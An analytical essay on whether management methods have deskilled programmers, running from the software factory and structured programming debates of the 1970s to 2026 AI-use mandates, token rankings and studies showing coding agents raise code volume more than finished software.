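A firm that cannot find enough experts and a firm that is tired of bargaining with them would both hire this way. Hitachi certainly had a shortage of experts, and its customers were complaining about defects. The evidence for firms in general is weaker. Cusumano (1987), in *The "Software Factory" Reconsidered*, surveyed managers at 38 facilities in Japan and the United States and found Japanese firms well ahead in factory methods, but only assumed that a shortage of programmers might have led some managers to adopt them. Neither Munson nor Atchley complained, as Taylor had, that workers were holding back output. The SDC study's interviews were all with managers, however, and a programmer might have described the factory differently.

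### What the coders knew about the system

System knowledge is an understanding of what a system does, why it was built that way and how it can fail. SDC's factory kept much of this knowledge in a different place from the programmers. Suppose the specification for a police system requires emergency calls to be listed in the order they arrive. A programmer who has sat with the dispatchers will ask what should happen when ten people report the same shooting, but one in Santa Monica with only the specification may well implement it as written.

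Bratman and Court saw this risk in 1977 and hoped that a standard procedure for communicating between the sites would deal with it. They also saw a benefit, because people who cannot talk across a desk have to write things down. Munson thought this had partly worked. The factory did not get better requirements from customers, but the handover exposed gaps that, on an ordinary project, could pass into the code without senior managers noticing. Managers could then at least plan for the missing parts.

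Written specifications did not replace knowing the subject, though. The 1975 article had cited research finding little connection between programmers' experience and their productivity as a sign that the field lacked a proper body of knowledge. Looking back in 1987, Munson said that understanding a bank or a radar was almost as important as understanding how to program, and that there was "no management or technical substitute for your people understanding the problem". He thought this mattered most at the lowest level, where coders decide whatever a specification leaves implicit. Some program managers had kept their work away from the factory for this reason, so their resistance looks less like mere defence of territory.

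A separate test group only partly makes up for the loss. It can catch code that departs from the specification, and may be franker about its faults than the people who wrote it. But if the specification is wrong, testers who know the application no better than the coders will probably pass the program.

The factory also preserved knowledge by keeping people together. SDC normally broke up a team when its project ended, so the next project began with people who had not worked together. In the factory, some who had worked on one air-defence system went on to build a second. Munson called this the reuse of people and ranked it almost as high as the reuse of code. It depended on giving the same staff similar work, which SDC could rarely do. When the factory dissolved, its programmers moved to the customers' sites, where they could specialise in one kind of application.

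Fujitsu had the same problem but kept its factory. It began in 1977 with about 100 people converting existing programs to run on new machines, work that needed little contact with customers. It then added 200 more to write new programs from specifications written elsewhere, and found that many projects required working closely with customers or having access to their confidential information. So it let the factory staff do the detailed design, and eventually the whole design where they had the expertise. Cusumano adds that better tools and libraries of reusable code had by then allowed less experienced programmers to build complete systems on their own. Fujitsu had reunited design and coding while needing less skill for both, which one would not expect from Braverman's scheme.

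The division between design and coding persisted in Japan. The four companies' own engineers came to do the critical design, project management and quality checks, while subsidiaries and subcontractors wrote most of the code. At Hitachi's larger site in 1991, at least 4,000 of the 7,000 software developers came from other firms. A programmer from one of those firms who thought a specification was dangerous might have had to tell the company paying for the work.

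## Did earlier programming methods deskill programmers?

In the early 1970s, IBM and others promoted new programming methods that managers could adopt one at a time, without setting up a software factory. Two writers soon argued that the purpose of these methods was to deskill programmers. Philip Kraft, the sociologist who applied Braverman's argument to programming, published *Programmers and Managers* in 1977. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, published *In the Name of Efficiency* two years later. Both had interviewed programmers and their managers.

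### What Kraft and Greenbaum saw

Kraft's main target was structured programming, a way of writing programs that other people can follow. Many older programs were full of "go to" instructions, which make the computer jump to another line. A billing program might calculate a discount, jump hundreds of lines ahead to add tax, and jump back to a different place for customers abroad. The person who wrote it could probably follow the jumps, but a colleague might take days. A structured program uses only three patterns: one step after another, a choice between two steps, and a step repeated while a condition holds. IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974), a guide for managers, also suggested keeping each unit of code to about a page, so that programmers could understand it without relying on memory.

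Kraft called structured programming "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt", because it left programmers fewer ways to arrange a program's logic. He saw the same purpose in three other practices, which Robert Glass, a columnist for working programmers, summarises in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering* (Communications of the ACM). Prebuilt modules, or "canned programs", replaced code that programmers would otherwise have written. Chief programmer teams put a senior programmer in charge of a small group, an arrangement Kraft thought more hierarchical than any other in industry. Firms also locked the machine room, so programmers had to hand their programs to operators, which Kraft saw as separating "head" work from "hand" work. Greenbaum shared Kraft's view of structured programming but apparently not his worries about modules and teams.

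Kraft and Greenbaum both heard that programming had become less fun and more closely managed. Greenbaum contrasted the "rebel stock" of the 1960s with a new breed who were "more plodding". Programmers grumbled but did not resist, and Kraft was astounded at how readily they accepted their managers' view of the job. They may have consented, as the workers in Burawoy's machine shop did, or they may simply have liked the new methods. Rapid growth could also explain why the new breed seemed more plodding. According to *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, the United States had no programmers in 1945 and at least 100,000 by 1967. An occupation that grows so fast will take on many people less gifted than its pioneers, even if nobody in it loses any skill.

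In an earlier paper, *Pushing Professionalism*, Kraft (1974) argued that most managers could not tell whether a program was well written, so they had to accept what the programmer offered. In his view, managers found this intolerable because it threatened their authority, and they would accept some inefficiency to restore it. A firm that knowingly made that trade would be very good evidence of a control motive, but Kraft did not name one. He relied instead on a claim by Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, that programmers were more efficient when they controlled their own workplace.

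Kraft also admitted that chief programmer teams, modular programming and similar methods had only partly worked as means of control. Programming was hard to learn and had few fixed rules that a manager could use to check someone's performance. He argued that managers were therefore turning to "professionalism", splitting the work into graded jobs and presenting promotion between them as a career. He thought employers were pushing this on programmers who hardly cared. But in *Software as Labor Process*, the historians Nathan Ensmenger and William Aspray describe programmers in the 1960s who badly wanted professional standards, partly to keep out graduates of the new vocational schools.

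### Inventors and managers

Kraft conceded that the inventors of these methods had not intended to deskill anyone. He was certainly right about Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist most closely associated with structured programming, who wanted programs that people could prove correct. In his early text *Structured programming*, Dijkstra describes solving very difficult problems by first asking how to prove that a program met its requirements, then deriving the program from the proof. *Crisis, What Crisis?* (Haigh, 2010) quotes his opinion that good programming was probably beyond the average programmer of the day. Dijkstra hoped that better-qualified people would gradually replace these programmers, so he wanted the job to demand more skill.

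A manager could use the same idea for other purposes. The mathematicians Böhm and Jacopini had shown in 1966 that the three patterns are enough to write any program that can be drawn as a flowchart. *Structured Programming* (Mills, 1986), a retrospect by one of the method's champions at IBM, explains how this result helped managers. A programmer could no longer claim that a problem was too hard for a structured program, and if he said a structured version would run too slowly, the manager could ask to see one first. Taylor's slide rule had ended arguments about cutting metal in much the same way. We can therefore infer little about a buyer's motive from an inventor's, because the buyer may value an effect the inventor never thought about.

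In its 1974 guide, IBM promised managers that chief programmer teams would improve "both the manageability and the productivity of programming" by turning a "private art" into "public practice". The chief programmer designed the system and wrote its most critical parts. A backup programmer knew the design well enough to take over, and a librarian filed the output of every computer run, good or bad, where the whole team could see it.

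Some of this fits Braverman's scheme. IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973), written for NASA, describes an early team in which a secretary learned the librarian's job in two weeks. The firm no longer had to pay programmers to do filing, which is the saving Babbage described. But the team also brought senior people back to detailed coding, because IBM thought new languages and operating systems needed experts to use them well. Good chiefs were harder to select than expected. A firm that lets one such person design a system and write its core still depends heavily on an expert, even with a backup.

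Making code public can make it safer, since several readers are more likely than one to notice a dangerous fault. It also makes each programmer easier to replace. Customers would be better protected whether the manager wanted safer code or more replaceable programmers.

The word "control" has more than one meaning in these documents. Mills (1980), in *The management of software engineering*, says that management is mainly "intellectual control" of the engineering process, achieved through technical reviews, cost management and a suitable working environment. This is much closer to the control SDC's factory managers wanted over their projects than to the control Taylor fought the machinists for.

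Managers also had evidence that the methods worked. IBM wrote the software for NASA's Apollo programme and then for Skylab, a space station, with about 400 programmers on each. Both systems had two halves of similar complexity, one for training astronauts and flight controllers in simulations and one for controlling the mission. On Apollo, the programmers of the two halves were about equally productive. On Skylab, the mission half kept the old methods and did about as well as before, while the simulation half used structured programming and, according to Mills, tripled its productivity. Mills worked for IBM and does not give the underlying figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain. He also reports a fivefold gain for a project at the New York Times, where the team itself estimated that such teams could probably double normal productivity. Still, the Skylab comparison is better evidence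 than anything SDC produced, and a manager who believed it could have adopted structured programming for productivity alone, without wanting more control.

*The effect of programming team structures on programming tasks* compares chief programmer teams with Weinberg's "egoless" teams, whose members share decisions, and concludes that the success of either depends on the task. If a firm insisted on a chief for tasks where shared decisions worked better, it would need a reason other than output.

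### Dijkstra's review

Dijkstra (1978) reviewed Kraft's book in *A book review* and complained that Kraft stated his thesis "almost without any supporting evidence". Kraft wrote, for example, that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with cheaper young ones, but did not substantiate it. Elsewhere he quoted an article that, according to Dijkstra, did not support his point at all. Dijkstra's objections are serious, though he was hardly neutral, since Kraft had called structured programming the centrepiece of efforts to deskill programmers.

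Dijkstra could not believe that any manager he had met would dismiss experienced programmers, which he thought "a very foolish thing to do" because competent ones were so scarce. Ensmenger and Aspray's figures support him. About a quarter of the industry's programmers changed jobs each year in the late 1960s, and a firm that fired a good one might struggle to find another. But scarcity also gives managers a reason to reduce their future need for experts, even while keeping the ones they have. Ensmenger and Aspray write that many managers were eager to impose methods that promised to end their "dangerous dependency on programmer labor".

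Not everyone was as sure as Dijkstra that dismissals were foolish. Haigh quotes a 1974 Harvard Business Review article in which Gibson and Nolan described how firms bring overspending computer departments back under control. They warned that managers who refused to fire people "may simply prolong the crisis". Their concern was budgets, and their theory may have rested on a study of only three firms. But their advice was prominent, and it recommended dismissals that Dijkstra thought no manager would make.

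His best argument was that programming as a whole had come to require more intellectual ability. Machines had taken over much of the tedious clerical work because it was routine, leaving programmers with the work that was not, and people meanwhile wanted computers to do more ambitious things. Some older programmers with little formal training might struggle, but this was because the work had become too hard for them, the opposite of what Kraft described.

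Dijkstra added that the division of labour in Kraft's book might be an attempt to let "the less gifted" contribute. He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes, because firms can pay less for work that the less gifted can do, as Babbage had pointed out.

### What managers hoped for and what firms did

About three decades later, Glass found that most of what Kraft and Greenbaum had predicted was wrong. They expected deskilling to "continue and intensify", but software kept getting more complex. They expected managers to bring maintenance, the repair and alteration of existing programs, under bureaucratic control, but nobody has managed it. The locked machine room disappeared as computers spread. Structured programming gave way to object-oriented programming, which nobody accuses of deskilling. This last point is weaker, because Haigh describes structured programming softening into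 a general concern with good style, so it was partly absorbed into ordinary practice. Glass also infers skill from the complexity of the software rather than measuring it directly.

Even so, Glass agrees with Kraft and Greenbaum that managers "both then and now" supported formal methods to impose more control on programming. This is one practitioner's opinion, but he had no sympathy for the rest of their argument.

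Ensmenger and Aspray find the same wish in decades of advertising. General Electric offered a program called G-WIZ that would supposedly let managers do their own programming. IBM promoted its PL/1 language with a miniskirted "Susie Meyers", who had no programming experience and apparently needed none. Such advertisements are decent evidence of what sellers thought managers wanted, but poor evidence of what happened after the sale. Ensmenger and Aspray criticise Kraft for taking the management literature's claims at face value. In 1971 the sociologist Enid Mumford praised data processing for not accepting the ideas of Taylor's followers. Some firms looked for a balance between control and individual freedom, which comes close to Friedman's responsible autonomy. In 1999 Greenbaum still described information systems as a means for managers to control work.

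Ensmenger's *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* presents the period as a struggle between programmers who worked like craftsmen and managers who wanted to stop depending on them. The managers kept underestimating the work. On ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, scientists were supposed to plan each calculation, and women called coders were only supposed to translate the plan for the machine. The coders often had to revisit the mathematics to finish the job, and some scientists eventually left all of it to them. Later, managers hoped that programming languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL would remove the need for skilled programmers. Instead, the languages removed a lot of tedious work, which gave programmers more time for design and raised their status.

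Historians often explain all this as a response to a "software crisis" that experts declared at the NATO conference in Garmisch in 1968. Haigh doubts that story. The phrase appears only once in the conference proceedings, in an editors' aside, and Dijkstra popularised it in 1972. Most of the 56 people at Garmisch were researchers, and only five came from software and services firms. Nobody there ran a company's data-processing department, although the vast majority of programs were written inside organisations that used computers. The conference is therefore little evidence of what most programmers' employers wanted. Business managers complained about computing throughout these years, but usually blamed poor management and organisation rather than programming.

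### Why skill rose, and whether it still would

In 1965 the industry analyst Willis Ware estimated that analysing and defining the problem took at least half the hours in a programming project, and he thought no improvement in programming languages would shorten that work. Suppose a program takes 50 hours of analysis and 50 of coding, and a new tool does all the coding. Each program now takes 50 hours, all of which need skill. If the lower cost leads firms to order three times as many programs, they need 150 hours of programmers' time, up from 100. If they order only 1.5 times as many, they need 75 hours, a quarter less than before. The average hour takes more skill in both cases, but programmers keep their bargaining power only if orders grow enough.

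Haigh thinks that a great deal of programming was deskilled, but that this did not turn programmers into assembly-line workers. Once a job could be reduced to rote instructions, a computer could carry them out faster and more reliably than any clerk. Each new tool made programming cheaper and so raised the demand for programmers. Braverman's scheme depends on low-paid workers doing the simple parts, but in programming, computers tended to take those parts over entirely. (The Japanese subcontractors who coded other firms' designs are a partial exception.) Programmers did not necessarily gain more say over their work, and Haigh allowed that economic forces might yet reduce their pay, status and autonomy.

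Ware and Haigh both relied on the hard part of programming being difficult to automate, and coding agents may change that. A compiler follows written rules, but an agent that finishes a task that would take a skilled programmer a day has to work out many of the steps itself, including some of the analysis. If agents cut the human work on the 100-hour program to five hours, firms would have to order 20 times as many programs to need the same amount of programmers' time. Demand for software might grow that much, but that is a large increase to assume. If agents could supply the competence, they would also ease the scarcity that made dismissals look foolish to Dijkstra.

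Someone still has to decide what the billing system should do, and may have to know why an odd-looking check is there. That could leave programmers with the most demanding part of the old job, if they still understand the system well enough to do it. But a firm could also have them approve agents' changes at a set rate, which would be closer to the routine work Kraft predicted than anything structured programming produced.

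## What do today's AI-use mandates show about employers' motives?

Kraft did not name a firm that knowingly accepted less output in return for more control over its programmers. AI-use mandates look like a good place to search for such a firm. Under a mandate, an employer requires staff to use AI tools, and often measures their use or considers it in appraisals. It is odd for a firm to need a mandate, because most programmers will adopt a tool that saves them time without being told to, and requiring a tool that doesn't save them time costs the firm money.

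### Targets, rankings and appraisals

Some firms set a target for how many people use AI, or how often. Amazon, for example, wants more than 80 per cent of its developers to use it every week. Others set a target for the share of the work that AI produces. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article mostly about Chinese technology companies, describes an internet firm in Shenzhen where one department expects AI to write more than 80 per cent of each programmer's code. The firm checks every quarter, and a low figure can hurt the programmer's appraisal for that quarter. When a programmer uploads code, an internal system identifies the parts that AI wrote. The system requires programmers to follow a set procedure when they generate code, which some resent. Others post screenshots in a chat group to complain that the system has counted AI's code as their own.

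A quota like this can penalise extra work. Suppose a programmer uploads 900 lines written by an agent and 100 written by hand, so the agent's share is 90 per cent. If she then writes another 300 useful lines by hand, the agent's share falls to 69 per cent and she misses the target.

Firms also count tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. An agent left running overnight uses a lot of tokens whether or not it does anything useful. People in the industry call raising one's count on purpose "tokenmaxxing". Meta employees built a ranking of the 250 heaviest users, called Claudeonomics. In 30 days it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens, 281 billion of them from one person. The ranking disappeared two days after news of it got out, but Meta kept an official system that counts its engineers' tokens.

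These figures can affect someone's pay through appraisals. Huxiu cites reports that the consultancy Accenture has tied promotion to AI use, and that Alibaba's e-commerce business includes using AI tools in its staff's objectives. Some managers push staff to use AI without relying on figures. The founder of DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, said in April that he criticises anyone he catches writing a document by hand.

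### Amazon's push and its second thoughts

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, emailed all staff, predicting that AI would shrink the corporate workforce and urging them to learn to use it. The following March, the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) reported that managers had a dashboard showing which AI tools their staff used and how often. Some managers aimed to have 80 per cent of their team using AI weekly, and one principal engineer told his team that he checked the figures every day. Amazon had also added a question to its promotion form about how the candidate used AI.

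Amazon replied that it does not require teams to use AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. That may be literally true, but managers hardly need the instruction if the form includes a question about AI use.

The engineers Bansal interviewed complained mainly about speed. One said that management called speed "the number one priority", while she spent most of her time fixing faulty code from Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Another said managers' biggest question about any task was whether AI could do it faster. A colleague of his had reported that an agent saved about a week on one feature, but the code review contained dozens of comments about basic faults. An engineer quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* said her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools". A third engineer told Bansal that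 staff were saying Amazon had partly imported this monitoring from its warehouses and delivery drivers.

Bansal spoke to more than half a dozen current and former employees, out of a corporate workforce of roughly 350,000, and Amazon says the vast majority of its teams get a lot of value from the tools. The interviews show that some teams are under this pressure, but not how many. There is evidence of wider discontent, though. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) quotes a staff warning that the company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". According to People Matters, the signatories wanted an employee-led body with authority over how Amazon deploys AI and whether it makes AI-related layoffs.

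Amazon's employees also had a ranking, KiroRank, and some of them had agents do pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was only a trial version, and that Amazon counts tokens to understand costs and discourages using them to judge developers' productivity. Burawoy's machinists similarly made a game of their quotas, but their game produced parts rather than computing bills. Employees built both KiroRank and Claudeonomics, so neither is good evidence of what managers wanted, though the players presumably thought that large numbers impressed someone above them.

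On 27 October Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers. Terkowitz (2026), a vice-president, explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the company counted tokens because the long-term outcomes it would rather measure arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. Terkowitz calls the usage measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes the line that drew the most attention: if an engineer's work does not benefit from today's tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". Amazon wants the engineer to document why, tell colleagues and take it to a manager.

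However, Amazon kept the measures. Terkowitz writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that AI will be at the centre of software engineering whatever the best practices turn out to be. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that managers should look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI use to learn why they are not using it effectively, and at those around the 90th to check that they deliver correspondingly more. Terkowitz also thinks it appropriate for engineers to consider these figures when thinking about their careers, but Tilo notes that it is unclear from the memo whether the figures count in formal reviews.

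### How staff respond

A survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a software consultancy, suggests that Amazon is not unusual. Sugue (2026) reports in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* that 52 per cent of respondents use AI more often than necessary because their organisation expects it. 47 per cent said their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58 per cent said AI use is becoming a formal performance measure. Just over a third feared losing their jobs if they did not use it.

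Sugue also writes that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show managers they are adopting it, but the figures don't establish that, because someone can use AI more than necessary and still use it mostly for good reasons. The answers are also developers' impressions of their employers, who may see things differently. And developers can dislike the pressure to use AI but still like the tool. The Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding* (2026), a smaller survey of 240 British and American developers, reports that 87 per cent found that "vibe coding", in which AI writes code from a description, saved them time.

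*Coercion is All You Need?*, a study presented in August 2026, uses interviews with software engineers at American technology companies to explain how mandates come about. Its main finding is that the mandates do not yet amount to "the deskilling of the 20th century", because workers still hold the knowledge of how to do the work. Executives who have bought AI tools therefore leave it to rank-and-file workers to work out how to make the tools profitable. Unlike Taylor, who studied metal-cutting before he gave machinists their orders, these executives issue commands without first studying the work, and the commands often don't match what the engineers know about using the tools well.

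The study describes five types of response. "Adopters" make AI part of their expertise. "Jockeys" volunteer to run the compulsory tools for their colleagues, which may give them more power inside the firm. "Peripheral users" comply, but only on tasks outside their core expertise. "Artisans" regard code as a craft and reject the tools as a threat to it. "Ideologues" went into programming to avoid work that harms society, and resist AI for that reason. Interviews like these can identify types but can't show how common each one is.

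An employer could not tell these people apart by counting tokens. A peripheral user who gives an agent many trivial jobs may look like an adopter. An artisan will rank near the bottom, beside an engineer who tested the tool carefully and found that it gives wrong answers about the billing system.

### Two hundred queries a month

The best evidence on what people do under a usage target comes from outside programming. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The staff worked in sales, research and development, technical support and administration, and the assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with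 a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2 per cent of monthly pay for repeated failures.

By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had used the assistant at least once, and the rest had still not tried it despite the fines. Among those who used it in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31 per cent of queries either repeated one the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

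In July headquarters halved the target after staff complained that it took too much time. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight more switched by December, and fifteen kept the old target of 200. The researchers could therefore compare similar branches under different targets in the same month. The lower target cut monthly queries by about 29 per person, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by only about three, which could easily be chance. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent.

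The sales figure is less certain than the other results because it comes from only eight branches. The study also cannot show how the original mandate affected sales, because the mandate began everywhere at once. Programmers might respond differently from salespeople, since an agent can use tokens by itself while a salesperson has to type 200 questions. But the study shows that a firm can raise measured use above the level that is best for the firm.

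### What the tests show

Amazon's engineering leaders believe that output has risen among the heaviest users of its agents, so the company is not knowingly keeping agents that add no output. The leaders may be wrong, since good teams might simply adopt new tools first, but their motive depends on what they believe. A manager who wrongly thinks a tool doubles output still has a productivity motive for imposing it.

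Amazon's habit of measuring use instead of results is more suspicious, but Terkowitz fairly answers that the results of software take time to appear and are hard to attribute. That answer works less well for the medical-device firm, which knew what each salesperson sold every month and still threatened to fine them over queries. It works badly for the Shenzhen quota, which a programmer can miss by doing more work. Amazon has since adopted "normalised deployments", which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. That is closer to results than a token count, but a firm that cared only about useful code would give the same credit for code written by hand.

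The mandates cover administrators and analysts as well as senior engineers, rather than singling out the staff who are hardest to replace. A firm worried about relying on the three people who understand its billing system would be unlikely to start by requiring 200 queries from everyone in the office. Some employers do ask staff to put their own knowledge into the tools. One Amazon engineer said she now has to write detailed procedures for the AI, which felt like training it "to essentially replace you". Huxiu describes an animator who trained an assistant to draw her company's characters reliably and lost her job soon afterwards. Managers could use this method against irreplaceable experts, but the Amazon engineer was early in her career, so her account isn't an example of that.

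Judging by sales elsewhere, the fifteen branches that kept the 200-query target come close to a case of managers rejecting a better arrangement because it left staff more discretion. But these branches did not have the researchers' estimates, and at least some were waiting for written instructions. Headquarters had the text of every query but lowered the target without looking at any, whereas managers intent on control would probably have looked.

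### Other motives, and the retreat of 2026

During 2026 several firms backed away from crude targets for AI use. Meta's ranking and KiroRank were gone by June, and in July The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that incentives were changing "as costs start to hit home". Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, had earlier called embracing AI "a baseline expectation". In September he complained of "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that make more work for the colleagues who review them.

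Employers may mandate AI use simply because people put off learning new tools. Fewer than one in six of the medical-device firm's staff tried the assistant unprompted, and three months of pressure brought in many more. A firm with this motive should push hard at first and then ease off, as this one did. It would also exempt staff who had already learned the tool, but this firm held its early volunteers to the same quota as everyone else. They too sent fewer pointless queries once the firm lowered the quota. Amazon's continued interest in every team's usage also fits this motive poorly, unless Amazon thinks there is always more to learn, which is quite possible given how fast AI is changing.

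Huxiu attributes the mandates more to managers' fear of falling behind than to a wish to save labour. Yao Jinbo, the chairman of the classified-advertising company 58.com, told his teams to use as many tokens as they could whatever the cost, and asked when they would run out of graphics chips. Elsewhere, employees have passed off their own proposals as AI's work to get them approved. Managers gain neither output nor control from this, so they seem to be following a fashion. Several firms abandoned it at the same time in 2026, as one would expect of a fashion, but they were all getting larger bills by then, which would have had the same effect.

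Pressure from investors is a plausible motive for the mandates, but there is little direct evidence for it. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and executives can report rising usage long before there are profits. Investors would presumably also dislike paying for agents to do nothing, so the retreat is consistent with this motive but only weak evidence for it.

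Vendors have an extra reason to push their staff to use AI, because customers may not buy a coding agent that its maker's own engineers avoid. Amazon sells one, and Terkowitz introduces the memo as a possible "model for our customers". According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that process those tokens. According to the Miami Herald, Microsoft cancelled one division's licences for Claude Code, a rival's agent, because of the cost, and moved its engineers to a GitHub Copilot tool that Microsoft sells. A vendor that wants to know whether its product works would also shut down a ranking that encouraged inflated figures. But this motive cannot apply to the medical-device company, which built its assistant for its own staff.

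Cost-cutting explains a good deal about the mandates. Amazon laid off 30,000 corporate staff in the four months before Bansal's article, though it denied that AI or finances were behind the cuts. One of those laid off described the "unspoken math" that a firm that automates two hours of someone's job has to turn those hours into a saving. Amazon has also been recruiting, according to the headline of Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. It may be replacing expensive people with cheaper ones, as Babbage would have advised, but we would need to know how senior the laid-off staff were to tell.

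Cost also explains the retreat without much help from anything else. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* cites figures from Jellyfish, an analytics firm, in which the heaviest users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average for twice the output. Suppose a programmer costs $15,000 a month and an average user, who finishes ten features, adds $500 in tokens. Each feature costs $1,550. A heavy user finishes 20 features with $5,000 of tokens, or $1,000 each, so a thrifty manager should encourage heavy use. If the average token bill rises to $3,000, the average user's features cost $1,800 each and the heavy user's $2,250, and the same manager should discourage it. (This assumes that the tokens caused the extra output, which the figures don't show.)

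Firms gave up crude targets once they became expensive, which weakens the case that control was the main motive. It doesn't rule that motive out, because a firm can drop a token target and lose very little control. Amazon limited who could see team-wide usage figures, but in its October advice it assumed that managers could still compare teams. These mandates have made it easier for managers to see how programmers work, whether or not anyone adopted them for that purpose.

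Other parts of Amazon's memo fit Braverman's account less well. Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026) summarises a passage in which Amazon says that engineers close to customers and products make better use of agents, that many lost this closeness as the company grew, and that it wants to "reverse this trend". An engineer who decides what to build as well as building it is harder to replace. Managers must also have done production work with AI themselves and be able to describe one task where it helped and one where it did not. This would make them better at judging an engineer's objections, and also at spotting a padded estimate.

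Amazon invites engineers to report when AI does not help, but engineers who do so will also tend to use it less, and so may end up in the 10th percentile that managers are watching. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by an AI governance consultant, argues that if usage figures affect careers, engineers will move such findings to private channels and leaders will manage on filtered evidence. That would matter most when an engineer finds that an agent's code is unsafe. The engineer could keep quiet about it and still have acceptable usage figures by giving the agent a few harmless jobs each week.

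## Do coding agents deliver the output and predictability that managers want?

If coding agents give a firm much more software for its money, we don't need a control motive to explain why it buys them. Agents do produce more code, but so far the gains in finished software look much smaller.

### More code than finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured output and predictability at 718 firms, using data from the analytics firm Jellyfish. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings. The two economists could therefore follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature.

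Firms that buy AI tools differ from firms that don't, so Chen and Stratton mainly compared firms that adopted agents at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March, a similar firm adopts them in September, and output between February and June grows by 25 per cent at the first and 5 per cent at the second, they would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take, which should have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but a firm that is trying to grow quickly may also speed up its legal approval.

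They looked at agents separately from assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat window. A commit is a saved change to the code. A pull request is a larger set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review.

| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
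| Tasks and projects finished | Small rise, could be chance | Small rise, could be chance; a rise above 12% is unlikely |

All three increases in code are statistically significant for agents, but only the rise in commits is significant for assistants. Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams had started taking on bigger tasks, which would hide some of the gain in finished work. They predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average. In an earlier post, they dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so the firms counted as adopters would include some programmers who hardly use the tool. That should lower the figures for code and finished work alike, so it can't explain the gap between them.

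For agents, they trace the gap to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers made more comments. Suppose a billing team writes 100 changes a month, each takes an hour to review, and reviewers have 110 hours a month for the work. Agents raise the number of changes to 130. If each still takes an hour to review, the reviewers can check 110, and output rises by 10 per cent. If agents' changes are harder to check and take 1.1 hours each, the reviewers can check only 100, so output stays the same and 30 changes are left waiting.

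*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits, but published only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

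Demirer and colleagues summarise the gap with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how well AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage of the work. At 1 or above, a firm could keep raising output by adding code alone. At 0.25 it soon hits a ceiling. If code and review start at the same level and count equally, a standard production function with this elasticity is:

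output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

With review fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The calculation uses equal weights for illustration. The GitHub data come mainly from public projects and leave out most of the software that firms write for themselves.

A firm can get past this ceiling if it accepts less human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Over ten months, the monthly average rose from about 21 to 44. The researchers attribute between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold increase to AI, because they can't tell how much of a company-wide surge in early 2026 came from AI. Total pull requests tripled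 while the pool of reviewers grew by only half, and AI reviewers soon checked more of the changes than people did. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, though that is a crude measure of quality.

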